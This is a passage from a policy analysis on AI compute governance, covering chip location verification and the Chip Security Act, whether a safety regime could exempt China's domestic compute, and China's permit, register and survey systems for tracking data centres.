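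O'Gara and colleagues suggest using satellites to verify location in places like this. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake, but the authenticated service on Europe's Galileo system may be harder to fake. Data centres would probably need antennas, the scheme's operators would have to pay for satellite access, and the chip might need a secure clock nearby.

### What a reply can and cannot show

A fast reply proves that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because a nearby chip could be on a congested line. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location if they can't rule that out. Regulators would have to apply that rule carefully. If a scheme covered 5 million chips and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each month, inspectors would have 5,000 false alarms a month to investigate.

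The method can also show that a chip is not where its owner declared it to be. If a chip registered in Malaysia answered a Hong Kong server within 3 milliseconds, it would have to be within 450 km of Hong Kong. A smuggler would probably avoid this by keeping the chip from answering at all. The usual sign of smuggling would then be a missing answer, which could also mean that the chip had broken or that the data centre had cut itself off from the internet for security. Someone would have to visit the site to find out which. O'Gara and colleagues list data centres that are cut off from the internet as an unsolved problem.

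A location check does not show what a chip is computing or for whom. A Chinese developer could rent chips in Johor and train a dangerous model on them, and the chips would still pass every check. Regulators would need the cloud company's records to discover the training. However, O'Gara and colleagues expect new methods of training across scattered computers to weaken location checks less than most other mechanisms, because each chip is checked separately.

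The most serious attack is to copy a chip's private key onto another device. An owner who could read the key could leave that device in Johor to answer the challenges and send the real chip to Shenzhen. Forwarding the challenges to Shenzhen would not work, because the longer trip would delay the replies. Attackers could also flood the landmark servers with traffic or tamper with their clocks, so a scheme would need many well-protected servers. At least one published protocol gives correct results even when an attacker controls some of the servers.

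How much protection the key needs depends on who might try to extract it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who fear being caught from those who don't. A cloud company in Singapore that depends on Nvidia belongs in the first group. The owner of a chip already smuggled into China may belong in the second, but extracting the key would help only if a device outside China could keep using it to answer location checks. Doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive.

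### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, mainly to let customers monitor the performance of chips in several data centres. Nvidia told Reuters at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

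On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia saying that customers can use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

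The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, or about 2% of the 4.5 million chips that McGuire assumed Nvidia made in 2025 alone. The new requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It would not cover a smuggler who bought servers through a shell company and never installed the software.

Nvidia acted under considerable political pressure. Its customer Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling to China, and BIS added it to the Entity List on 23 November. In October Nvidia had dismissed known chip diversion as insignificant. By 3 December Huang, whom the board had reinstated as chief executive after eleven days, had acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip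 smuggling*.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks like these by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. It had not become law by early December, but lawmakers were circulating versions of its text for the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions of some kind.

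News reports conflict on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, citing a statement from the House committee on China, says the bill requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the bill does not force companies to build in tracking or a remote off switch.

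The committee's text, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, largely explains the difference. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips, to reliably verify whether they had been diverted. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or even regular audits at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea adds that the department could count companies' existing security practices and waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

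The bill could therefore produce either a worldwide system of signed replies or little more than scheduled visits. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require the visits to be random. An operator who knows the date could borrow servers to fill the empty racks. The bill also applies to re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it might cover some older chips when they change hands, but not those that stay with their first owner.

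If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the department would have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. If Beijing let the RTX PRO 5500 cards in, most of them would have reached China by then. The bill might not cover them, because Nvidia designed the similar card it offered in 2025 to comply with American limits.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Both statements could be roughly true. Making a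 chip answer a server is simple, but it is harder to make millions of chips answer reliably with keys that no owner can copy.

Cost is a weaker objection. According to Infobae, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that signals from the chip would be cheaper than the bill's other options. Millions of brief electronic replies should cost less than sending inspectors to every site.

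### The Chinese complaint about back doors

Location checks might drive away the Chinese buyers they are meant to cover. In July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act's introduction, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged back doors in the H20. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but the next month Beijing issued its instruction to avoid the H20.

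The security complaint may have been partly a pretext, but it may still be hard to get Chinese buyers to accept location checks. A government looking for a reason to refuse American chips could much more easily cite a tracking feature required by American law than a hidden one it could not prove.

A location check alone does not let anyone read a chip's data or switch it off. Beijing could still reasonably see it as a first step toward such control, because the chip would need firmware from Nvidia and a regular connection to foreign servers, and later firmware could do more than check location. O'Gara and colleagues discuss combining location checks with a lock that would stop chips from working in prohibited places. Foster plans to propose a bill next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

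Buyers elsewhere might object too. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares the bill to the satellite controls of the 1990s, which he voted for and which sent business to Europe. It says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison may fit better over time, but for now Huawei has few chips to export, and a Malaysian cloud company that switched to them to avoid sending a few signed messages would lose a lot of performance.

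### Voluntary checks and other countries

Making the check voluntary and rewarding buyers who accept it could reduce the resistance. O'Gara and colleagues think reliable location reports could let companies keep selling to countries that Washington might otherwise restrict because of smuggling. BIS could, for example, approve licences for Malaysia and Singapore faster when the chips report their location. Smugglers would not volunteer, but inspectors could spend more time on the chips that didn't report.

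A location check can also be designed to reveal very little about the chip's owner. The server has to identify the chip and time its reply, but it doesn't need access to any data or code. It could report to the regulator only whether the chip was in an approved country. Several governments could run the landmark servers, so that no single one could fake a result. The firmware could be open to inspection, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for their security chip. China might accept such a design as part of an agreement that also covered American chips, but it has much less reason to accept one that Washington imposes to enforce a ban.

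Location checks would be useful even if China never bought another American chip, because they could cover the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A future safety regulator could use a current record of which chips were in Malaysia or Thailand to work out which data centres to ask for customer records. Location checks would also help with smuggled chips. If a chip stopped responding, there would at least be a record of its last known location and an owner to question.

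Better tracking would also make the existing bans more effective, giving Chinese companies that rely on smuggled chips more reason to order from Huawei. The checks would probably add only modestly to that pressure, because Beijing's purchases of foreign chips are already small and uncertain. The records the checks created outside China would be useful whichever chips Beijing chose to buy.

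## Whether a safety regime can leave out a small Chinese output

The argument for keeping China dependent on foreign chips assumes that a safety regime must cover Chinese compute to be worth having. But if China makes few chips of its own, perhaps a regime could limit everyone else's training runs and exempt China's.

Whether a safety regime can leave out a small Chinese output depends on China's share of the world's AI compute and on how much compute a single dangerous training run needs. China's share is small, but even a country with a very small share could have enough compute for such a run.

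### A tenth of the world's compute

Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These estimates rely on customs records, which smugglers try to keep their chips out of. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million in all. (An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by an H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.)

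The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a higher figure of 4.6 million for late 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips. That forecast predates Washington's November restrictions on remote use, so it may be too high.

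Leaving out Chinese-made chips would be a much smaller exemption than leaving out China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it might produce around 1 million in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. That percentage would fall even though Huawei's output rose slightly, so a regulator who tracked only the percentage would think the danger was shrinking.

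### What one Chinese data centre could train

DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia is a useful test. Its 160,000 or more Ascend 950DT chips would be about half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Suppose that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, that training uses 30% of this speed on average, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

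160,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^26 operations

That is close to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July 2025. The data centre would hold about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.35% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

A site of this size already exists. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre, also in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second, which on paper equals 160,000 chips at 10^15 each. Horinger uses Huawei's older 910B and 910C chips. Its compute is in three buildings in two parts of the campus, so a developer would have to link the buildings for a single run.

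The assumed speed is right for the 950DT only at 8-bit precision. Developers can do much of a training run in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model, but they have to keep rounding errors from building up. A developer who preferred 16-bit numbers would probably get half the speed. Horinger's older chips would probably need 16-bit numbers.

The 30% utilization figure is reasonable if the run finishes. In DeepSeek's tests, the Ascend 910C achieved a share of its peak speed about three-quarters as large as the H100's. If a good H100 cluster achieves 40% of its peak, a similar Ascend cluster would achieve about 30%.

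Faults are a bigger problem at this scale. If each chip halted the run once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a run on 160,000 chips would halt after about every 19 minutes of work. If each restart took five minutes, the developer would lose about a fifth of the total time. Spare chips and frequent saving would reduce the loss, but less reliable chips would increase it.

The chips also have to exchange results. Huawei's largest tightly linked system due in 2026 holds 8,192 chips, so a run on 160,000 chips would need about 20 such systems. Even within one system, messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the measurements needed to judge how well these links perform. The Straits Times reports that Huawei's technology will soon allow clusters of up to 100,000 chips, which is fewer than the run would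 need.

DeepSeek also plans to use its 160,000 chips to run models for users, not to train them. A company that diverted them to a training run for 100 days would have to turn customers away. The hardware cost would be easier to bear. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, the chips would cost $3.2 billion, and 100 days of a five-year life would account for about $175 million of that. A government that considered the run important could easily pay this, or order the company to provide the chips.

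| Assumptions | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 30% of peak speed | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit numbers at half the speed | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Also losing a fifth of the time to faults | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Also keeping half the chips for users | 0.8 × 10^26 |

The last figure is about a sixth of the Grok 4 estimate, and a run twice as long would double it.

Software is harder to include in the calculation, because a fault that engineers can't fix may stop a training run altogether. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. Epoch AI elsewhere describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, but thinks developers could train on them at extra cost when Western chips are scarce. Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips,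 according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If that is true, the software can already support a run on about a third as many chips as DeepSeek's planned site would hold.

A run of 4 × 10^26 operations would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Grok 4 has been on sale since 2025 without causing a catastrophe, and leading runs have grown since then. McGuire estimates that compute for leading training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. On that trend, a leading run at the end of 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as the run in the example.

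### How soon the same chips would be enough

Better algorithms make the same cluster more useful each year. The table uses the range Barnett cites, a 3- to 60-fold improvement a year, to show how long it would take before 4.1 × 10^26 operations could produce an ability that needs more compute today. The middle rate of 10-fold is only an illustration.

| Compute the ability needs today | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 60 times a year |
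|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10^28 operations | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 9 months |
| 10^29 operations | 5 years | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |

Nobody knows which row, if any, describes a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett points out that researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. But unless the danger lies far beyond today's largest runs, or algorithmic progress slows sharply, within a few years a cluster like Horinger would be large enough to train such a model.

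These rates come from a period when researchers everywhere published and copied one another's methods. If the regime's members restricted research as well as training, as Barnett proposes, progress might slow for China too. But China's researchers could continue their work, and some researchers from member countries might move there.

### The case for leaving China out

The most capable systems usually appear first where there is the most compute, which is not in China. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, close to the 80,000 that Epoch AI lists as the world record two years earlier. That record has since doubled about every seven months, while Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 by early 2028. Chinese developers may have larger clusters of Nvidia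 chips, but the comparison shows how far behind the clusters of domestic chips are.

A regime without China could also start sooner. The United States and its allies could limit training in their own data centres without China's agreement. Neither the United States nor China has yet shown any willingness to accept the other's inspectors, so waiting for China might delay the regime until it was too late.

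The time such a regime would gain depends on how far behind China is and how quickly it catches up. For a rough estimate:

Delay in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in what China's compute can achieve)

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. If China added no chips and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, China would reach a given ability 2.5 years after American developers. If algorithms became 60 times as efficient each year, the delay would be eight months. Epoch AI says the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If China's training compute also grew at that rate, the delay would be about 16 months with the slower algorithmic progress and about seven months with the faster.

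The institute estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only about 6.5 months. It attributes part of their success to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, an article on a trading-news website, says the institute thinks the lag would be about 13 months without distillation. This account is second-hand, but the reasoning is plausible. It supports the case for a partial regime, because Chinese developers would have no stronger models to copy if American developers stopped building them.

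Aarne and Petrie can tolerate small gaps in coverage, and Barnett accepts that a few states that refused to comply "might be manageable" through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. Both views apply better to a small country with a few thousand chips than to China, which has nuclear weapons, refines most of the world's rare earths and has a data centre that could already attempt a training run on the scale of Grok 4's.

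### The case against an exemption

If the regime stopped American developers just short of a dangerous ability, Chinese developers could still reach it a year or two later, and the regime's members would have no authority over how anyone used it. Members could prolong this delay only by persuading Beijing to join or by slowing China's progress in some other way, and both might be harder once China was close to taking the lead.

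One training run could also undo the regime everywhere. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes them, people in member countries can download the model and run it on a few processors, and no government can recall the copies. Even if the developer keeps the weights private and later promises to delete them, nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

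An exemption would also make it harder for other countries to keep the rules. American companies would ask why they had to stop while a competitor continued, and defence officials would ask the same about China's armed forces. The United States could tolerate the exemption while its lead was large, but not if the limit let China catch up. Barnett wants rivals covered for this reason, and Aarne and Petrie say that most practical goals need some assurance that everyone relevant is following the rules.

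The exempt country's compute might not stay small either. A ban on large runs elsewhere would make chips more valuable in the one place where developers could still do them. Smugglers would have more reason to send chips there, and foreign developers might try to rent compute there. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already delivered 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for about eight clusters of the size in the example.

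### Which aims a partial regime could serve

If the aim is to slow the world's most advanced AI development, a regime without China could work for perhaps a year or two. Most of the world's largest clusters are in the United States, so most of the slowdown would come from American restraint. The calculation suggests the delay could be as short as seven months, and it would shrink as China added chips.

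That delay might be long enough to prepare defences. Suppose a new kind of model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and companies needed nine months to repair the most important systems. A delay of 16 months would be enough, but seven months would not. Defenders might also need the model themselves to find the flaws. In that case, limiting who could use it would make more sense than banning its training.

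Governments would need to know how much time they had left, and they could learn this only partly without Beijing's permission. Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling towers, with help from company disclosures, to work out when Horinger's buildings opened. But satellite images would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

If a regime aims to prevent a capability from existing anywhere, it must cover Chinese compute, even if China's share of the world's AI compute falls to 1%. The regime could cover more than 99% of the world's AI compute and still fail because of one cluster outside it.

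A regime with that aim could still ignore small clusters if it did so in every country and defined "small" by what a cluster could train. If it exempted clusters that could not perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, the limit would be about 39,000 Ascend 950DTs running at 30% of peak speed. Two years later, keeping exempt clusters from training models with the same abilities would require lowering the limit to about 4,300 chips if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, or to 11 chips if they became 60 times as efficient each year.

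## Beijing's capacity to oversee its own AI compute

The Chinese government has authority over a cluster like Horinger, and a regime that left China out would not. A data center in China needs Chinese building permits and electricity even if no foreign government can withhold or switch off its chips. How much this authority helps with safety depends on whether Chinese officials can see and direct the country's AI compute, whether they would do so for safety reasons, and whether outsiders could confirm that they had. Most of the public evidence concerns the tools officials have for monitoring and directing compute, which they seem to have built mainly to save energy and get more use out of expensive hardware.

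### Permits and electricity

Officials learn about a large data centre before construction begins. Since September 2025, measures from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, have required developers to pass an energy review before starting work. According to LexisNexis China's *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025), officials also rely on the review when they accept the finished building and supervise its operation.

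The size of a project determines who reviews it, and the limits are in tonnes of coal equivalent a year. One tonne holds about 8,140 kilowatt-hours of energy, which is close to what one H100 uses in a year at full power. In China's largest data centres, cooling and other overheads add 34% on average to the electricity that the computers use:

0.7 kilowatts × 1.34 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8,200 kilowatt-hours ≈ 1 tonne

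The table applies this to the limits in Zhejiang province's draft rules for the reviews, *浙江省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法*. The NDRC's own limit may count the fuel burned to generate the electricity, which would be roughly 2.5 tonnes per H100.

| Yearly energy use (tonnes) | Reviewer | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–5,000 | County | 1,000–5,000 |
| 5,000–10,000 | City | 5,000–10,000 |
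| 10,000–50,000 | City, with a copy to the province | 10,000–50,000 |
| Above 50,000 | Province | Above 50,000 |
| Above 500,000, in key sectors | NDRC | Above about 200,000 |

Zhejiang could therefore approve a site with 100,000 H100s, the top of Barnett's range for training a leading model, without an NDRC energy review. Beijing could presumably ask for the file, but central planners would not automatically see it.

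The central government has more say over where large data centres are built. Its 2024 action plan for data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, steers new ones towards national computing hubs. Under the plan, a city whose existing data centres are less than half full after a year in operation should in principle plan no more large ones.

Local officials also inspect some sites. Shanghai's energy inspections for 2025 included data centres with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展2025年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025). The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's *2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果* lists two data-centre projects that officials checked online in December 2025 without finding violations. These checks cover compliance with energy rules, so they would not reveal what model the chips were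 training.

Shanghai comes closer to asking what computing centres are used for. The commission's *上海市智算中心建设导则（2025年版）* (2025), a set of guidelines for AI computing centres, requires developers to define a centre's purpose, technical design and intended users before building it.

### A national register of compute

China is also building a register of its computing power. In July 2024 it opened a public platform that could record whether a provider's compute was real, available and in use, according to China Services Info's *China's first public computing power interconnection service platform launched in Chongqing*. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that ten provinces connected their own platforms to a national one in August 2025. A month later, all 31 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities had linked their systems for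 identifying compute, according to GMT8 Press (2025).

A plan on the Shanghai government's website, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes how regional branches of the register should work:

1. A provider registers its compute with the branch.
2. The branch gives that compute a standard identifier.
3. The provider connects its systems, so that the branch can see the capacity and offer it to customers.
4. A gateway collects operating information in real time from the data centre, the platform that rents it out and the applications that use it.

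If China's effort to connect its data centres works, officials will know a good deal about every connected one. But *Plan to Promote Computing Power Connectivity* (Science and Technology Daily, 2025) describes a national target for 2028 that covers "public computing power", which probably excludes clusters that a company builds only for itself.

At the end of 2025, officials could schedule work on only a small part of China's compute. The country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute in total, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A national platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could assign jobs to 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of that total. Global Times does not say how much compute the 1,129 facilities held. They are probably not all of China's data centres, since Jiangsu province alone had 284, according to the provincial government's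 *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

Safety officials would care most about the largest clusters, which make a much shorter list. China had 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025, and Xiao's *时代的选择，算电协同发展的现实约束与破解之道* (2026) specifies that each had at least 10,000 AI cards, the low end of Barnett's range. Many of the cards are weaker than an H100, but a government of China's size could manage to monitor 42 clusters.

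Beijing also collects data on compute through a compulsory annual survey. Under the National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), central state-owned companies, banks, leading laboratories and many technology firms must report their computing power by the end of February. Laboratories list owned and rented compute separately, along with the number of large models they have built. The forms have no field for the type of chip or the size of a training run. The form for large companies in other industries is meant for those with their own data centres, but it has no field for computing power. A private carmaker could complete it without disclosing how much compute it owned.

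Beijing may soon control more of the compute directly. It is considering a data-centre network that would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*. The state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it, and at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers. The plan was at an early stage in June 2026, and the sum excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. That month the NDRC said market forces would play the decisive role in the national network (Zhang 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*).

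### Counting chips at the factory

Chip independence could make this oversight easier. Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024, of which about 820,000 were Chinese, according to IDC figures cited in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, a 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute. The other 1.9 million or so reached China through distributors, server makers and, in some cases, smugglers, so officials could not trace them all through one company's records.

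Fewer companies handle domestic chips, because Huawei and its smaller rivals mostly depend on SMIC to make them. Officials could compare SMIC's production records with those of the packaging and memory companies. Suppose Huawei reported 250,000 new chips, each with eight memory stacks, but its suppliers had delivered 2.4 million stacks. The reported chips would account for 2 million, and Huawei would have to show that the other 400,000, enough for 50,000 more chips, were in storage or had failed.

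Chinese officials may already have much of this information. In November 2025, *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reported that the government was intervening in how SMIC's output was allocated and trying to put Huawei first. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* and TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* repeat the story, but all three rely on the same Wall Street Journal reporting, which cites unnamed sources. If that reporting is accurate, officials must know at least roughly how much SMIC can make, because they could not ration its output otherwise.

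Beijing can refuse chips to developers as well as allocate them, and it has already used this power on imports by rationing the H200. Refusing chips could prevent a developer from building a larger cluster, but not from training on the one it already has.

Counting advanced chips will become harder as more factories make them. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked chipmakers also want to start or expand production. Officials also need to track chips from the factory to the data centre to know which ones could train a model together, but published descriptions of the national identifiers refer to computing resources rather than individual chips.

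### What the official records may miss

Plans for coordination are easier to find than evidence that it works. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, found that sources on China document official mandates more fully than cases in which officials corrected a decision after someone challenged it. The best-documented failure is partly idle data centres. CAICT says use varies widely, with particular problems at centres built by local governments or state-owned investment companies, and urges officials to prevent a rush into duplicate projects. In 2026, Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, described both long-term idle capacity and periodic shortages.

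Some cities report much higher use of their compute. An official in Beijing said that more than 700 million yuan in subsidies since 2023 had helped raise use of the city's compute above 85%, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин планира да натрупа около 200 000 петафлопа изчислителна мощ*. The figure comes from the city itself, which was promoting the policy.

Local governments have reasons to keep building data centres and to overstate the results. Chongqing's June 2026 plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, aims for 100,000 petaflops of schedulable AI compute by 2027, nearly as much as the national platform could schedule nationwide at the end of 2025. An official with such a target gains little by reporting an empty data centre. The same city government may also review the data centre's energy use, so central officials probably need to check local figures themselves.

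Idle centres are a smaller problem for safety than for public finances. CAICT says that centres of around 100 petaflops, equivalent to about 100 H100s, are suitable for adapting existing models, while training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of 10,000 cards. But small centres may become able to train large models together. In the companies' own tests, China Unicom reported training a model on computers up to 300 kilometres apart at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, and China Mobile reported 98% for a model with 70 billion parameters. If the method works across many sites, a hundred small centres could do the work of 10,000 H100s, and officials who watched only the 42 largest clusters could miss the training run.

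Smuggled chips do not appear in import records, but they may be included in the compute totals. Because the annual survey has no field for chip type, a company could report the computing power of a smuggled Nvidia cluster without revealing its origin. It could also omit the cluster. Officials check returns mainly by comparing them with earlier ones and asking about large changes. This method would not expose a cluster that a company had never reported.

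Military sites are probably the hardest for civilian agencies to oversee. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that AI compute may sit in sensitive military facilities. The survey's instructions tell secret defence companies to use their public names, so some of their returns may reveal little about what they do. China's military leaders presumably know what compute they own, but the National Data Administration may not, and it would have little power to stop the military from using that compute.

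### Whether Beijing would use these tools for safety

None of the tools described here takes effect at a set amount of training compute. Energy reviews depend on energy use, and whether a company is surveyed depends mostly on its type and revenue. Chinese regulators also keep a register of AI services, which listed 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. But the filing requirement applies only to services for the public, so a developer could complete a very large training run and use the model internally without filing anything.

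Chinese regulation has begun to cover the most advanced AI models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) found few Chinese laws aimed at them, but noted that the government had expanded its 2021 algorithm registry to include them. A draft AI law also pointed towards broader rules with stronger enforcement. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) adds that a group of influential Chinese scholars had proposed thresholds based on training compute. The papers show that such thresholds had supporters in China, but not that regulators had adopted them by then. Regulators may have done so since.

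Official statements about monitoring compute can be mistaken for plans to oversee AI. The plan for the compute register includes a system for *anquan* monitoring, and *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The rest of the plan mentions vulnerability scans and the protection of networks and data, which suggests the monitoring is meant to keep the service running and hackers out. The government's March 2026 work report called for stronger national monitoring and scheduling of compute, but Xiao's summary lists this among infrastructure projects. Xi's remark to Trump about keeping AI under human control is better evidence of concern about AI itself, although he did not connect it to compute.

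Officials could add a safety trigger to the existing system without new chips. A training run of 10^26 operations on Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, at the same 30% of peak speed as in the DeepSeek example, would take:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 93 million chip-hours

Regulators could require data centres to use their billing records to report any customer approaching that total. They would need a separate reporting requirement for companies that train on their own clusters, including some of the most capable developers.

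Beijing has reasons to leave such a limit out. It wants more computing power and wider use of AI, and a limit would slow the companies it is trying to help overcome American export controls. It might accept that slowdown if it thought a model could threaten its control of the country. This is a guess about motives, but a government that already reviews chatbots before the public can use them would probably not ignore a system it believed nobody could control.

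### What outsiders can check

China has long been absent from the TOP500, but it does publish figures on its compute, though they are hard to compare. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives a total for all computing, measured at 32-bit precision, while CAICT's figure covers AI compute at 16-bit precision. The last row of the table starts from Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, which reports that the region had 315,000 petaflops, including 297,000 for AI, or about a seventh of the national total.

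| Date | Published or implied total (petaflops) | Number format | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 280,000, all computing | 32-bit | Not comparable |
| June 2025 | 788,000, AI only | 16-bit | 800,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590,000, AI only | Not stated | 1.6 million if 16-bit |
| May 2026 | 2.1–2.2 million | Not stated | 2.1–2.2 million if 16-bit |

China's official count of AI compute apparently doubled in the second half of 2025. China may have installed that much new compute, or officials may have counted more sites or changed the number format in which they measure compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply a total of about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 without smuggled chips and about 2 million with them. The official total falls between the two, so it does not show whether officials count smuggled chips.

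Regional figures allow a more useful check. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents come to about 80,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, roughly a quarter of the AI compute that Inner Mongolia reported. Researchers could use satellite images to estimate the compute at other large sites and see how much of the regional total remained unexplained. They have much less information about chip factories. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its plants as "advanced", according to KrASIA.

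If Beijing announced that it had stopped a dangerous training run, outsiders could do little to confirm this from public sources. They might notice that the developer released no new model, but the run could also have failed, or the developer could have kept the result secret. To confirm the claim, they would need inspections or measurements inside the data centre, which would require Beijing's consent.

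China's own records could make those inspections more reliable. Local governments hold the energy reviews, companies have filed survey returns since 2025, and SMIC and its suppliers keep production records. Officials and companies created these records for other purposes, before anyone had a reason to deceive a foreign inspector, and someone who later wanted to hide a large cluster would have to alter several sets of them consistently. But Chinese law forbids giving outsiders survey returns that identify a company, or using them for anything except statistics. Beijing would have to change that law or collect the information again before inspectors, or even its own safety regulators, could use it.
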